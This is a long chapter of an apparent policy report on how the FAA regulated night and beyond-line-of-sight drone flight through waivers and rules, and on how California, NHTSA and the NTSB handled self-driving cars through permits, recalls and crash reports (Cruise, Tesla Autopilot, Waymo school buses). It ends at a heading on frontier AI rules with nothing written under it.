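Part 107 let people who passed a written test fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds for business without an exemption. They had to fly in daylight or twilight, keep the drone in sight, and avoid flying over people who were not involved in the flight. Operators could apply for a waiver of any of these limits by showing that the flight would be safe. By August 2018 the FAA had granted about 2,000 waivers, nearly 92% of them for night flights.

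### From night waivers to a night rule

The FAA had excluded night flights from Part 107 because people find it hard to judge distances in the dark. A single light can also seem to move if someone stares at it for several seconds, so a drone operator might misjudge where the drone or another aircraft was. These concerns were sensible, but they came from general knowledge about eyesight, not from drone accidents.

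In February 2019 the FAA proposed to make night flights routine if the drone had an anti-collision light visible from three miles away and its pilot had completed training or a test on the hazards of night flying. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2019), which also covered daytime flights over people, reports that operators had requested 4,837 night waivers by the end of 2017. The FAA had granted 1,233 and refused 2,256, mostly because the applications lacked necessary information. It had received no reports of accidents under a night waiver. Reviewing the requests had also led it to consider lighting and the pilot's knowledge the most important safeguards.

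Besides the waivers, the FAA relied on research into how well people see lights against a dark sky, and on one staged encounter. BNSF Railway, a partner in the FAA's Pathfinder trial programme, flew a drone at night near an aircraft with a pilot on board. The two pilots spotted each other's aircraft more easily than by day because of the lights. The FAA's record of this test is its correspondence with BNSF's staff.

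The three-mile requirement predated the waivers and the test. The FAA had set that distance in 1982 for ultralights, very light one-person aircraft, and had applied it to drones flying at twilight in 2016, though it acknowledged that the analogy was imprecise. In April 2016 it had given a company, Industrial Skyworks, an exemption to fly at night with lights visible from 5,000 feet, slightly less than a mile, and had called those lights adequate. The FAA cited no comparison of the two distances. The remedy came largely from an older advance rule, as it had in the FTC's early data security orders.

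More than 900 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and some had relevant data. Two air ambulance associations pointed out that 36% of medical helicopter flights between 1998 and 2017 took place at night, but 49% of accidents did. That makes a night flight about 1.7 times as likely to end in an accident as a day flight. These figures were about helicopters and did not show that drones added to the danger. But the associations knew how many flights their accidents came from, and the FAA did not have that information for drones.

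An association of crop-spraying pilots cited a 2015 test in Colorado where pilots flying low over fields struggled to spot a small drone. The FAA replied that only four pilots had taken part and that they had flown in daylight. The criticism was fair, though the FAA's own staged encounter was no larger. Comments did lead to one improvement, a requirement in the final rule that the anti-collision light flash.

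By the time the FAA published the final rule in January 2021, it had issued more than 4,000 night waivers. It wrote that flights under these waivers "have been conducted safely". Neither the proposal nor the final rule, in discussing night operations, gives the number of flights or hours flown by waiver holders.

The waivers did give the FAA a good administrative reason to write a rule. Thousands of operators wanted to do nearly the same thing under nearly the same conditions, the situation in which Kaplow's analysis favours rules. The FAA estimated that the whole package, including flights over people, would save about $81 million a year, partly because its staff would process fewer waivers.

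### What "no accidents reported" can show

The 3/*n* limit used earlier for harmless recombinant clones applies to accident-free flights too, but the FAA didn't know *n*, the number of flights. The table uses invented flight counts to show how much this matters. Its last column assumes that operators report only one accident in five.

| Flights under each of 4,000 waivers | Total flights | Highest likely accident rate if operators report every accident | Highest likely rate if they report one in five |
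| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 500 | 2 million | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 130,000 |

Suppose operators make a million night flights a year once the rule is in force. With the first row's 40,000 flights and full reporting, the clean record would be compatible with up to about 75 accidents a year. With the second row's two million flights, it would be compatible with at most one or two. In either case, the true number could be zero.

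Part 107 also requires operators to report only serious injuries and damage of more than $500 to other people's property. The main worry about night flying was a collision with another aircraft, but an operator whose drone narrowly missed a helicopter did not have to report it. Near misses are much more common than collisions, so reports of them would have revealed a problem sooner. Pilots could report them voluntarily, including through aviation's confidential reporting system.

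The FAA received reports of drone sightings, mostly from pilots. The Inspector General analysed 1,411 of them from November 2014 to January 2016. In 71%, the drone was reportedly at or above 400 feet, and in 4% the pilot had swerved or declared a near miss. The FAA chose not to rely on sighting reports for the night rule because many lacked the detail needed to verify them. That was defensible, since a pilot can easily mistake a bird or a balloon for a drone, but it left the FAA with no usable measure of near misses.

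Waiver holders were probably also more careful than the people who would fly after the rule changed. They had completed an application that the FAA often rejected, and they could lose their waivers. Under the new rule, any certified drone pilot could fly at night after the extra training.

Still, I think the waivers were evidence that night flying was not very dangerous. Thousands of operators had flown under them over four years, and a drone that brought down a helicopter would have been hard to hide. Similar reasoning supported looser rules for recombinant DNA, where the clean record was also better evidence about disasters than about small harms. The waivers are weaker evidence for the rule's specific conditions, because the FAA never compared flights with different lights or training.

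The FAA had issued only nine waivers for flights over people when it proposed its rule on them, too few to rely on, so it used research on how badly a falling drone injures someone. One category of drone must cause less injury than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy, roughly what a one-pound weight has after falling 11 feet. A second category, with tighter limits on where it may fly, has a threshold of 25 foot-pounds. An expert committee had recommended a similar approach in 2016 after less than six weeks' work, but had not estimated how often drones fail in the air. Commenters objected that the proposal paid too little attention to reliability, and the FAA added a category for drones that have earned an airworthiness certificate.

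By September 2020 the FAA had issued 175 waivers for flights over people, again with no reported injuries. The waivers confirmed a design that the agency had already chosen.

### Information that nobody analysed

The Inspector General concluded in *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018), an audit of Part 107 waivers, that the FAA was missing chances to gather information for future rules. The FAA had refused 73% of the requests to depart from Part 107's operating limits, and often explained its reasons poorly. It had inspected few of the operators with waivers, so it could not tell whether they were following the waivers' conditions.

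The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the FAA's safety data unreliable as well. GAO's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) reports that the FAA had received more than 6,000 reports of drone sightings since 2014 but could not verify that most of them involved small drones, which rarely show up on radar. The FAA lacked the data to assess the likelihood and severity of some risks, and relied on experts' judgement for others. It was developing a survey of how much drone users fly, which could have helped fill the gap in the night-flight evidence.

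This audit led the FAA to adopt a new policy in October 2019. Staff now use a standard template to record the risk analysis behind decisions on novel waivers and exemptions, and managers review that analysis. These records make it easier to compare one waiver or exemption with another.

The FAA also had test sites, which the same 2012 Act required. GAO reported in January 2020 that the agency was collecting data from thousands of research flights at these sites without a plan for analysing it. Other operators could not learn much from the flights either, because the companies using the sites wanted to protect their commercial secrets and the FAA published little about the results.

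In January 2023 GAO reported that applicants for more complex flights often could not tell what the FAA required. FAA officials preferred not to prescribe solutions, to leave room for new technology. This makes sense when nobody knows the best solution. But if the FAA does not explain why it accepted one company's application, the next company has to work out the answer again, and the permissions cannot serve as precedent.

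Some of the most useful knowledge about drone collisions came from outside the permission system, because safe flights under waivers could not show what a collision would do. By 2016 the FAA had approved thousands of operators but still did not know what a small drone would do to a jet engine. It commissioned research from a group of universities called ASSURE, which reported in November 2017 that a drone can do more structural damage to an airliner than a bird of the same weight, because its motors, battery and camera are harder than a bird's body.

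Regulators also learned a good deal from a single investigation. On 21 September 2017 a hobbyist's drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island, New York, and damaged a rotor blade. The helicopter landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the drone's buyer from a motor lodged in the helicopter. It found that he had deliberately flown the drone about two and a half miles away, where he could not see it, and had not known that the airspace was restricted. The Board published its findings in under three months. The hobbyist had no waiver, so the FAA's records of waiver holders would not have included the collision.

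Enforcement cases were less productive. By April 2016 the FAA had begun 30 and sent at least 625 letters educating operators about the rules, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. In many incidents it could not find out who had been flying the drone. In January 2021, alongside the night rule, it published a rule requiring most drones to broadcast their identity and location. The FAA had decided in 2019 to settle remote identification before allowing routine night flights, so the wait for the night rule was not only due to the time needed to learn about flying in the dark.

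### Flying out of sight

Companies that deliver packages or inspect long pipelines need to fly drones beyond visual line of sight, farther than the operator can see. BNSF Railway made such flights in a trial with the FAA in 2015. On 29 August 2016, the day Part 107 took effect, the FAA gave PrecisionHawk, a drone data company, a waiver for such flights. More than ten years later, operators still need a waiver or an exemption for them.

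These permissions were harder to turn into a general rule than the night waivers. An operator who can see the drone, day or night, can usually move it out of an aircraft's way. When the drone is out of sight, the operator needs another way to avoid aircraft, and operators proposed different methods for different places. Some posted observers along the route, others used radar or cameras, and others flew close to power lines or buildings, where aircraft seldom go. A method that works beside a power line in open country may not work over a suburb. The U.S. Supreme Court had cited such variation in 1947 as a reason for deciding cases individually, and here the variation also made the results hard to pool.

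The flights did reveal at least one unexpected failure. In December 2024 two Amazon delivery drones crashed on the same day at a test range in Oregon. Rain had caused false readings from their lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, so the drones' computers registered a landing and shut off the motors in mid-air. Amazon suspended deliveries in January 2025, changed the software, and resumed about two months later with the FAA's approval. The company found the cause and a likely remedy within about three months, but journalists took roughly five months to make the details public. Other companies with similar sensors would have benefited from hearing sooner. Amazon's own testing revealed the fault, though the company needed permission to fly at all.

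The FAA convened a committee of drone companies, pilots' groups and others, which recommended a general rule in March 2022. In 2023 the agency gave several companies broader permissions and said it would use data from the flights in its rulemaking. It was also running BEYOND, a trial programme with state and local governments. The first phase ended in 2025, according to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026). The second covers drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

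In May 2024 Congress told the FAA to propose a rule within four months. The agency published its proposal, Part 108, on 7 August 2025, almost eleven months late. A presidential order two months earlier had given it 30 days. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects the rule to make routine flights possible for emergency services, inspections and deliveries, but considers the design of its safety requirements critical.

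The most contested provision concerns right of way. Under Part 107, a drone must give way to every other aircraft. In some places, Part 108 would instead require pilots of aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to give way to drones. This requirement would not apply to aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the busiest airspace, or over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

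Ten years of waivers provide only limited evidence for this change, because the drones generally flew under the opposite rule. A waiver holder's clean record might show that its drone was good at avoiding aircraft, but not whether the pilot of a small aeroplane would see a drone in time to avoid it. The Colorado test that the FAA set aside when it wrote the night rule is more relevant, because it had pilots look for small drones in daylight. It used only four pilots, too few to settle the question, but a larger version would have been fairly easy to arrange.

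The FAA reopened public comment on this provision in January 2026. In February, GAO reported that the proposal would require drones to detect and avoid other aircraft, but that the FAA had not planned the further steps needed to let drones and other aircraft communicate with each other. DOT agreed that the FAA should set out responsibilities and technical milestones.

The White House began reviewing the final version on 10 July 2026. The law requires the FAA to issue it by 7 December, and Ryan reported on 3 December that the review was still under way.

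| | Night flight | Flight beyond visual line of sight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First permission | April 2016, the earliest exemption the FAA cites | August 2016, PrecisionHawk's waiver |
| Proposed general rule | February 2019 | August 2025 |
| Final general rule | January 2021 | Not yet published on 5 December 2026 |
| First permission to proposal | 2 years 10 months | 8 years 11 months |
| First permission to final rule | 4 years 9 months | More than 10 years 3 months |

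Counting from BNSF's 2015 trial would add about ten months to the second column. The night rule came sooner largely because most applicants could use the same light and training, and the FAA needed little new evidence to require both. Flights beyond visual line of sight raised questions about equipment, airspace and other pilots' behaviour. The FAA could have answered these only by collecting comparable data from many operators, and it was slow to organise that.

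## Autonomous vehicles, 2012 to 2026: permits, recalls and compulsory crash reports

Drone companies had to ask the FAA before they flew, but carmakers in the United States can sell a new model without asking any federal agency, as long as they certify that it meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards and can order a recall if a model turns out to have a safety defect. None of the standards covers how well a computer drives, so NHTSA has dealt with self-driving cars through recalls and, since 2021, compulsory crash reports, while California has required permits.

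### How NHTSA came to rely on recalls

When Congress began regulating car safety in 1966, it mainly wanted advance rules and added recalls almost as an afterthought. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) describes how these priorities were reversed. NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Carmakers could sue before anyone had tried to comply with a rule, and judges wanted real-world evidence that the required technology was practicable. Such evidence barely existed for technology carmakers had not yet installed.

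The same courts made recalls easy. NHTSA only had to show that a safety-related part had failed more than a trivial number of times. It did not have to explain why the part failed or show that anyone had been hurt, and it could count failures caused by owners' foreseeable misuse. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing major standards. When it returned to rulemaking around 2000, it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing.

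This easy legal test probably slowed learning, because an agency that can win without establishing a cause has less reason to look for one. It also let NHTSA rely on weak evidence, but only up to a point. NHTSA suffered a rare defeat over General Motors cars whose rear wheels allegedly locked too early, when its only evidence was consumer complaints. Its own publicity may have generated those complaints, and the cars turned out to be no worse than comparable models.

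Carmakers recalled about 147 million vehicles from 2011 to 2015. Mashaw and Harfst put the cost of recalls at roughly $4 billion a year but found almost no evidence of their benefits. NHTSA's advisory council said in 1976 that "no one knows" whether the benefits justified the cost. One later study estimated that recalling a model cut its accidents by about 10%, but a critic objected that the study had not ruled out other explanations. Mashaw and Harfst doubt that the benefits are large, since a 2008 federal study attributed only 2.4% of crashes to vehicle failure. They acknowledge that the law professor Cary Coglianese disputes their history. He told a Senate hearing in 2013 that the data do not show a shift from rules to recalls.

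Their doubt about the benefits applies less to driverless cars. Most crashes result from drivers' mistakes, which recalling an ordinary car cannot correct. When software drives, its errors are product defects, which the company can correct in every car within days.

### California's permits and disengagement reports

In 2012 California's legislature told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for self-driving cars. Since September 2014 companies have needed a DMV permit to test them on public roads and have had to report collisions within ten days. At first, every test car needed a trained driver behind the wheel. In April 2018 the DMV added permits for testing without a driver and for offering the cars to the public. A company that carries paying passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

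The 2014 rules also required companies to report each year how many miles they had driven in tests and how often they had disengaged the self-driving system. Companies had to count a disengagement if the technology failed or if safe driving required the human to take over immediately. Journalists used the figures to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

However, each company decided for itself when safety had required a takeover. In 2018 Apple's test cars averaged about 1.1 miles per disengagement, one of the worst results in the state. Midway through the year, Apple began separately counting disengagements that might have prevented a safety problem or a traffic violation. Its cars averaged about 2,000 miles per disengagement of that kind.

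Google's first report, which covered testing up to November 2015, included a better measure. Its test drivers had taken over for safety reasons 69 times. Engineers replayed each episode in a simulator and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. This was Google's own estimate, but it separated dangerous moments from cautious ones. The DMV did not require other companies to make such estimates.

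A company could also improve its ranking by testing on quiet roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reported 27 disengagements in about 770,000 miles in 2020, among the best results in California, but no one could tell from that figure what its cars would do after hitting someone.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

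Cruise's staff met officials from NHTSA, the DMV and the San Francisco mayor's office the next day. By then more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to a later inquiry by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. The inquiry found that staff had planned to play the full video without commentary. Their internet connection kept failing, so officials may not have seen the whole recording, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also showed journalists a clip that ended before the dragging.

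The DMV said it had seen only the part of the video up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over. Exponent, an engineering consultancy working alongside Quinn Emanuel, confirmed this in a January 2024 report. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, it had only a 5% to 39% chance of seeing at least one in the roughly 5 million driverless miles it had driven. Longer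 testing before the DMV granted the permit would therefore probably not have revealed the problem.

The penalties came later and were mostly for concealment. Cruise agreed to pay the Public Utilities Commission $112,500 in 2024. It also paid NHTSA $1.5 million because its first crash reports had left out the dragging. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the following month, so nobody learned whether the corrected software worked in driverless service.

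The suspension protected the public within 22 days, before anyone outside Cruise had established the cause. Cruise then investigated itself with unusual openness, partly because it wanted its permits back. Case-by-case permission has these advantages when the regulator can withdraw it. But the DMV could act on the dragging only after learning of it from another agency, and a company with more to hide and fewer witnesses might have concealed it for longer.

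California's rules also missed failures that caused no collision. In the first eight months of 2023, San Francisco's fire department logged more than 50 incidents in which driverless cars got in the way of its crews. In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of system failures, hard braking and cars stuck in the road, and revised the proposal that December. It also sought formal powers to restrict a company's fleet size or operating area without suspending its permit.

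Since July 2026 a separate state law has allowed police to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Ten months earlier, officers in San Bruno had stopped a driverless car for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. Companies must pass these notices to the DMV within 72 hours, so the DMV can now learn about dangerous driving before it causes a crash.

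### Compulsory crash reports

In June 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on during the 30 seconds before impact. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least within a set area. Level 2 systems steer and control speed while a human supervises. Before the order, notice of crashes had been limited and inconsistent across companies, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

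For automated driving systems, the original order covered any crash on a public road that caused injury or property damage. For Level 2 systems, it covered crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Companies had to report the serious crashes within a day.

The order imposes a reporting duty, but NHTSA created it without notice and comment. It used its power to demand information for investigations and sent the same demand to about 100 companies at once. This let it act quickly but made the duty less permanent. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* describes a plan to turn the order into a permanent rule before its April 2026 expiry. Instead, NHTSA amended the order in April 2025 and was still using the amended version in 2026.

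The amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and "significantly eases" some of the obligations, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a driverless car's crash if it caused only minor damage, under $1,000. A tow alone no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable. Regulators lose little information about injuries, but they no longer receive reports of many small bumps that might have revealed a fault early.

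The order's main gap is that companies do not have to report how many miles their systems drive. When NHTSA published the first ten months of Level 2 reports in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes and Honda for 90. But Tesla had a large fleet using a Level 2 system, and its cars could report crashes automatically, while many competitors waited to hear from customers. The counts therefore could not be used to determine whose system was more dangerous. California's disengagement reports did include miles, but their count of failures was much less reliable than the federal one.

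### Tesla's Autopilot

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in August 2021, after 11 crashes at places where emergency vehicles had stopped. By then it was well known that drivers using Autopilot could stop paying attention. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot had driven into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, concluded in September 2017 that Autopilot had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. It asked Tesla and five other carmakers to monitor drivers better. By 2021 only Tesla had not replied.

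NHTSA had looked into the same crash and closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. It also reported that crashes serious enough to set off airbags had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed its automatic steering. Quality Control Systems, a statistics consultancy, sued for the data and found that NHTSA lacked complete mileage for most of the cars, so the agency's figure had no sound basis. For the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59%, but this figure was not reliable either because those cars may not have been typical.

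In the second, much more thorough investigation, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes that occurred by the end of August 2023. It set aside 489, for example because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot had been off or there was too little information. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In 145, the car left a slippery road. In 111, the driver had accidentally turned off the automatic steering.

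Of the 956 crashes in the investigation, 510 came from a review of compulsory reports filed under the Standing General Order. The earlier 446 came from a slower analysis of videos and vehicle data. Owners' complaints to NHTSA accounted for only 12 of the 467 relevant crashes, or 2.6%. That is close to the 2% assumed for complaints in the earlier invented example comparing methods of discovery, and the true share is lower because NHTSA did not hear of every crash.

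Investigators could establish the cause because they had evidence beyond the crash reports. For 109 of the frontal crashes, they could calculate how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard, and in 59 of those it was five seconds or more. In most crashes where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver had braked less than a second before impact or not at all. NHTSA also tested competing systems. Most let drivers adjust the steering by hand without switching the system off, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver and then switched off. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) calls Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with a system that did so much of the driving.

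NHTSA still could not say how often cars using Autopilot crashed. Tesla received automatic data mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. Tesla's published crash rates had the same limitation. NHTSA therefore based its finding on the pattern of avoidable crashes, using the foreseeable-misuse argument that courts had accepted in the 1970s.

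In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars and sent them software with more prominent warnings. By the end of 2025 it had updated 2,007,492 of them, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers paid more attention afterwards.

NHTSA began checking the remedy in April 2024, on the day it closed the investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of repaired cars and notes that owners had to turn on part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began in repaired and unrepaired cars. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled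 to believe" Tesla had done much analysis to prove the changes would help.

The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall do not show that the remedy failed completely. They amount to between four and five a month, compared with about 17 a month in the last year of the main investigation, when NHTSA found 216 relevant crashes. But this difference does not mean the remedy prevented three quarters of crashes, because Tesla was still installing the update during those months and investigators had reviewed the earlier crashes much more fully. To measure the remedy's effect, NHTSA would need to know how many miles drivers covered on Autopilot with the old software and with the new.

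### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, owns its cars and can see what they do. It found one serious failure much faster than Tesla's regulators had, but took longer to get rid of it.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove round it while children were getting off. Someone filmed it, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. The Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes, did not cover the incident because the car had not hit anything. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes earlier incidents as likely, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

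Waymo's engineers were already investigating a rise in such incidents, and identified a cause in October. The cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An August software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a Waymo was sometimes wrongly classified as blocking the school bus, and drove off. Waymo corrected this in all its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Its account of the cause appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

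The Austin school district in Texas, whose buses have cameras, had documented 19 violations. Its lawyer complained that five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. These five violations were weak evidence against the remedy, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November, but stronger evidence came in January.

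On 12 January 2026 a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB published these preliminary facts within two months. Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on 25 March.

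The January incident looked much like the earlier ones but was a different kind of failure. Waymo's update could correct how the software classified the scene, but not what a person in Michigan told it. Counting illegal passes would not have revealed the difference. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's full investigation to take 12 to 24 months, so a detailed finding on the remaining causes might not arrive until early 2028.

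On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

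Both statements could be true even if the remedy helped a good deal. Waymo's cars had driven with the faulty release for about eight weeks after the first known incident, but almost a year passed between the update and the new inquiry. If, to use invented figures, 40 incidents occurred in those eight weeks and 60 in the following year, most would have come after the update, even though the weekly rate had fallen from five to little more than one. NHTSA has withheld the total number of incidents, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates. The later incidents do prove that the update did not remove every cause.

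On 23 January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The company had to report the crash, and its report prompted NHTSA to open an investigation five days after the crash, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). For the school buses, opening an investigation had taken 25 days and depended on someone filming the car. The Standing General Order worked quickly once a car had hit someone, but like the FAA's reporting rule for drones, it leaves out near misses. Duties to report AI incidents can have the same weakness.

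| | Cruise: dragging a person after a crash | Tesla: drivers who stop watching | Waymo: passing school buses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First known occurrence | October 2023 | May 2016 | September 2025 |
| Time to a first explanation of the cause | 5 weeks | 16 months | Under 6 weeks |
| Time until the company began a remedy | 5 weeks | 7 years 7 months | 6 weeks |
| Evidence on the remedy | None from driverless service | 20 later crashes by April 2024, with no rate | Later incidents, with no public count |

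Cruise and Waymo moved faster than Tesla partly because they owned their fleets and nobody could blame a human driver. Cruise also could not operate without its permits. The NTSB understood Tesla's problem early. Most of the delay came between that finding and NHTSA's decision to treat drivers' inattention as a defect in the car.

### Crash rates with miles included

The Standing General Order does not require companies to report mileage, but Waymo publishes its own, so researchers can combine it with Waymo's compulsory crash reports to calculate crash rates. The largest peer-reviewed study of this kind is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo.

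The study covers Waymo's driving without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. For comparison, it uses police records and traffic data to estimate how often human drivers crash on similar roads in the same areas. The human rate gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most and includes an allowance for injury crashes not reported to the police.

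The study found that Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Waymo later claimed "twelve times fewer" such pedestrian crashes, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), which is equivalent to the study's 92%. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 85% less frequent, but that figure is based on two Waymo crashes, compared with about 13 expected for human drivers, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%.

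A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of crash reports, comparing claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, where human drivers would have had 78 and 26. Insurers have money at stake in deciding who was responsible, so claims are a useful check on a company's own description of its crashes.

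Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote both studies, which is a reason for doubt, but a weaker one than it would be without compulsory crash reports. Waymo links its published data to the reports it files with NHTSA, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, although they still have to rely on Waymo for the mileage. The Cruise case also showed that leaving facts out of those reports can lead to prosecution.

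The allowance for unreported human crashes also affects the size of the result. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. If Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than the adjusted human rate, it would have about 71% fewer than the unadjusted rate. That would still be a large reduction, so errors in the allowance are unlikely to reverse the conclusion.

The choice of comparison is harder to settle. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Swiss Re's study also compared Waymo with recent car models and still found about 90% fewer injury claims, but nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. Waymo also drove mostly on city streets in good weather during these studies, so the results provide little evidence about its safety in snow or on motorways, where it began carrying the public only in November 2025. A year later it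 recalled 4,488 vehicles after 11 entries into closed motorway lanes, and it kept its cars off motorways because it had no final remedy (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

Deaths are too rare for the published studies to compare death rates. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles. Using the same 3/*n* limit, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same, but Waymo often changes its software, and one release introduced the school-bus failure.

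Crash rates did not capture that failure, because Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still do something a careful driver would never do. Crash rates are good evidence for deciding whether driverless cars should be on the road at all, but investigating single incidents is better for finding out what to correct.

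Other companies' records allow much weaker conclusions because few publish comparable mileage. In March 2026, NHTSA escalated an investigation of how Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system performs in poor visibility, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*.

### Federal rules in late 2026

Several federal standards assume that a car has a human driver, so a company that wants to leave out the mirrors or windscreen wipers may need an exemption, much as drone companies did under the FAA's old rules. In April 2025 NHTSA opened one exemption programme to American-made vehicles. It had previously covered only foreign ones, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025). These exemptions cover missing equipment, and NHTSA still has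 no general standard for how well the software drives.

On 3 September 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" as part of a national strategy. In the same announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, it promised to remove unnecessary barriers and work towards consistent rules.

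Congress has not passed a general law on driverless cars. The House approved one in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. Lawmakers have often put car safety provisions into the large bills that renew highway funding. House leaders introduced the latest of these bills in May 2026, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026). In November, campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon it, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026).

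If NHTSA writes a standard for driving competence, it will have evidence it lacked in the 1970s, when courts rejected rules for technology that hardly anyone had used. Waymo's mileage shows that a low injury rate is possible on city streets, and the recalls provide a list of situations to test, such as school buses and people trapped under a car. But a standard based on what Waymo already does would fit the pattern Mashaw and Harfst found in NHTSA's rules after 2000, which mostly required what the industry was already doing. It would push weaker companies to catch up but do little to reveal failures that Waymo has not yet had.

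## Advance rules for frontier AI, 2023 to mid-2026

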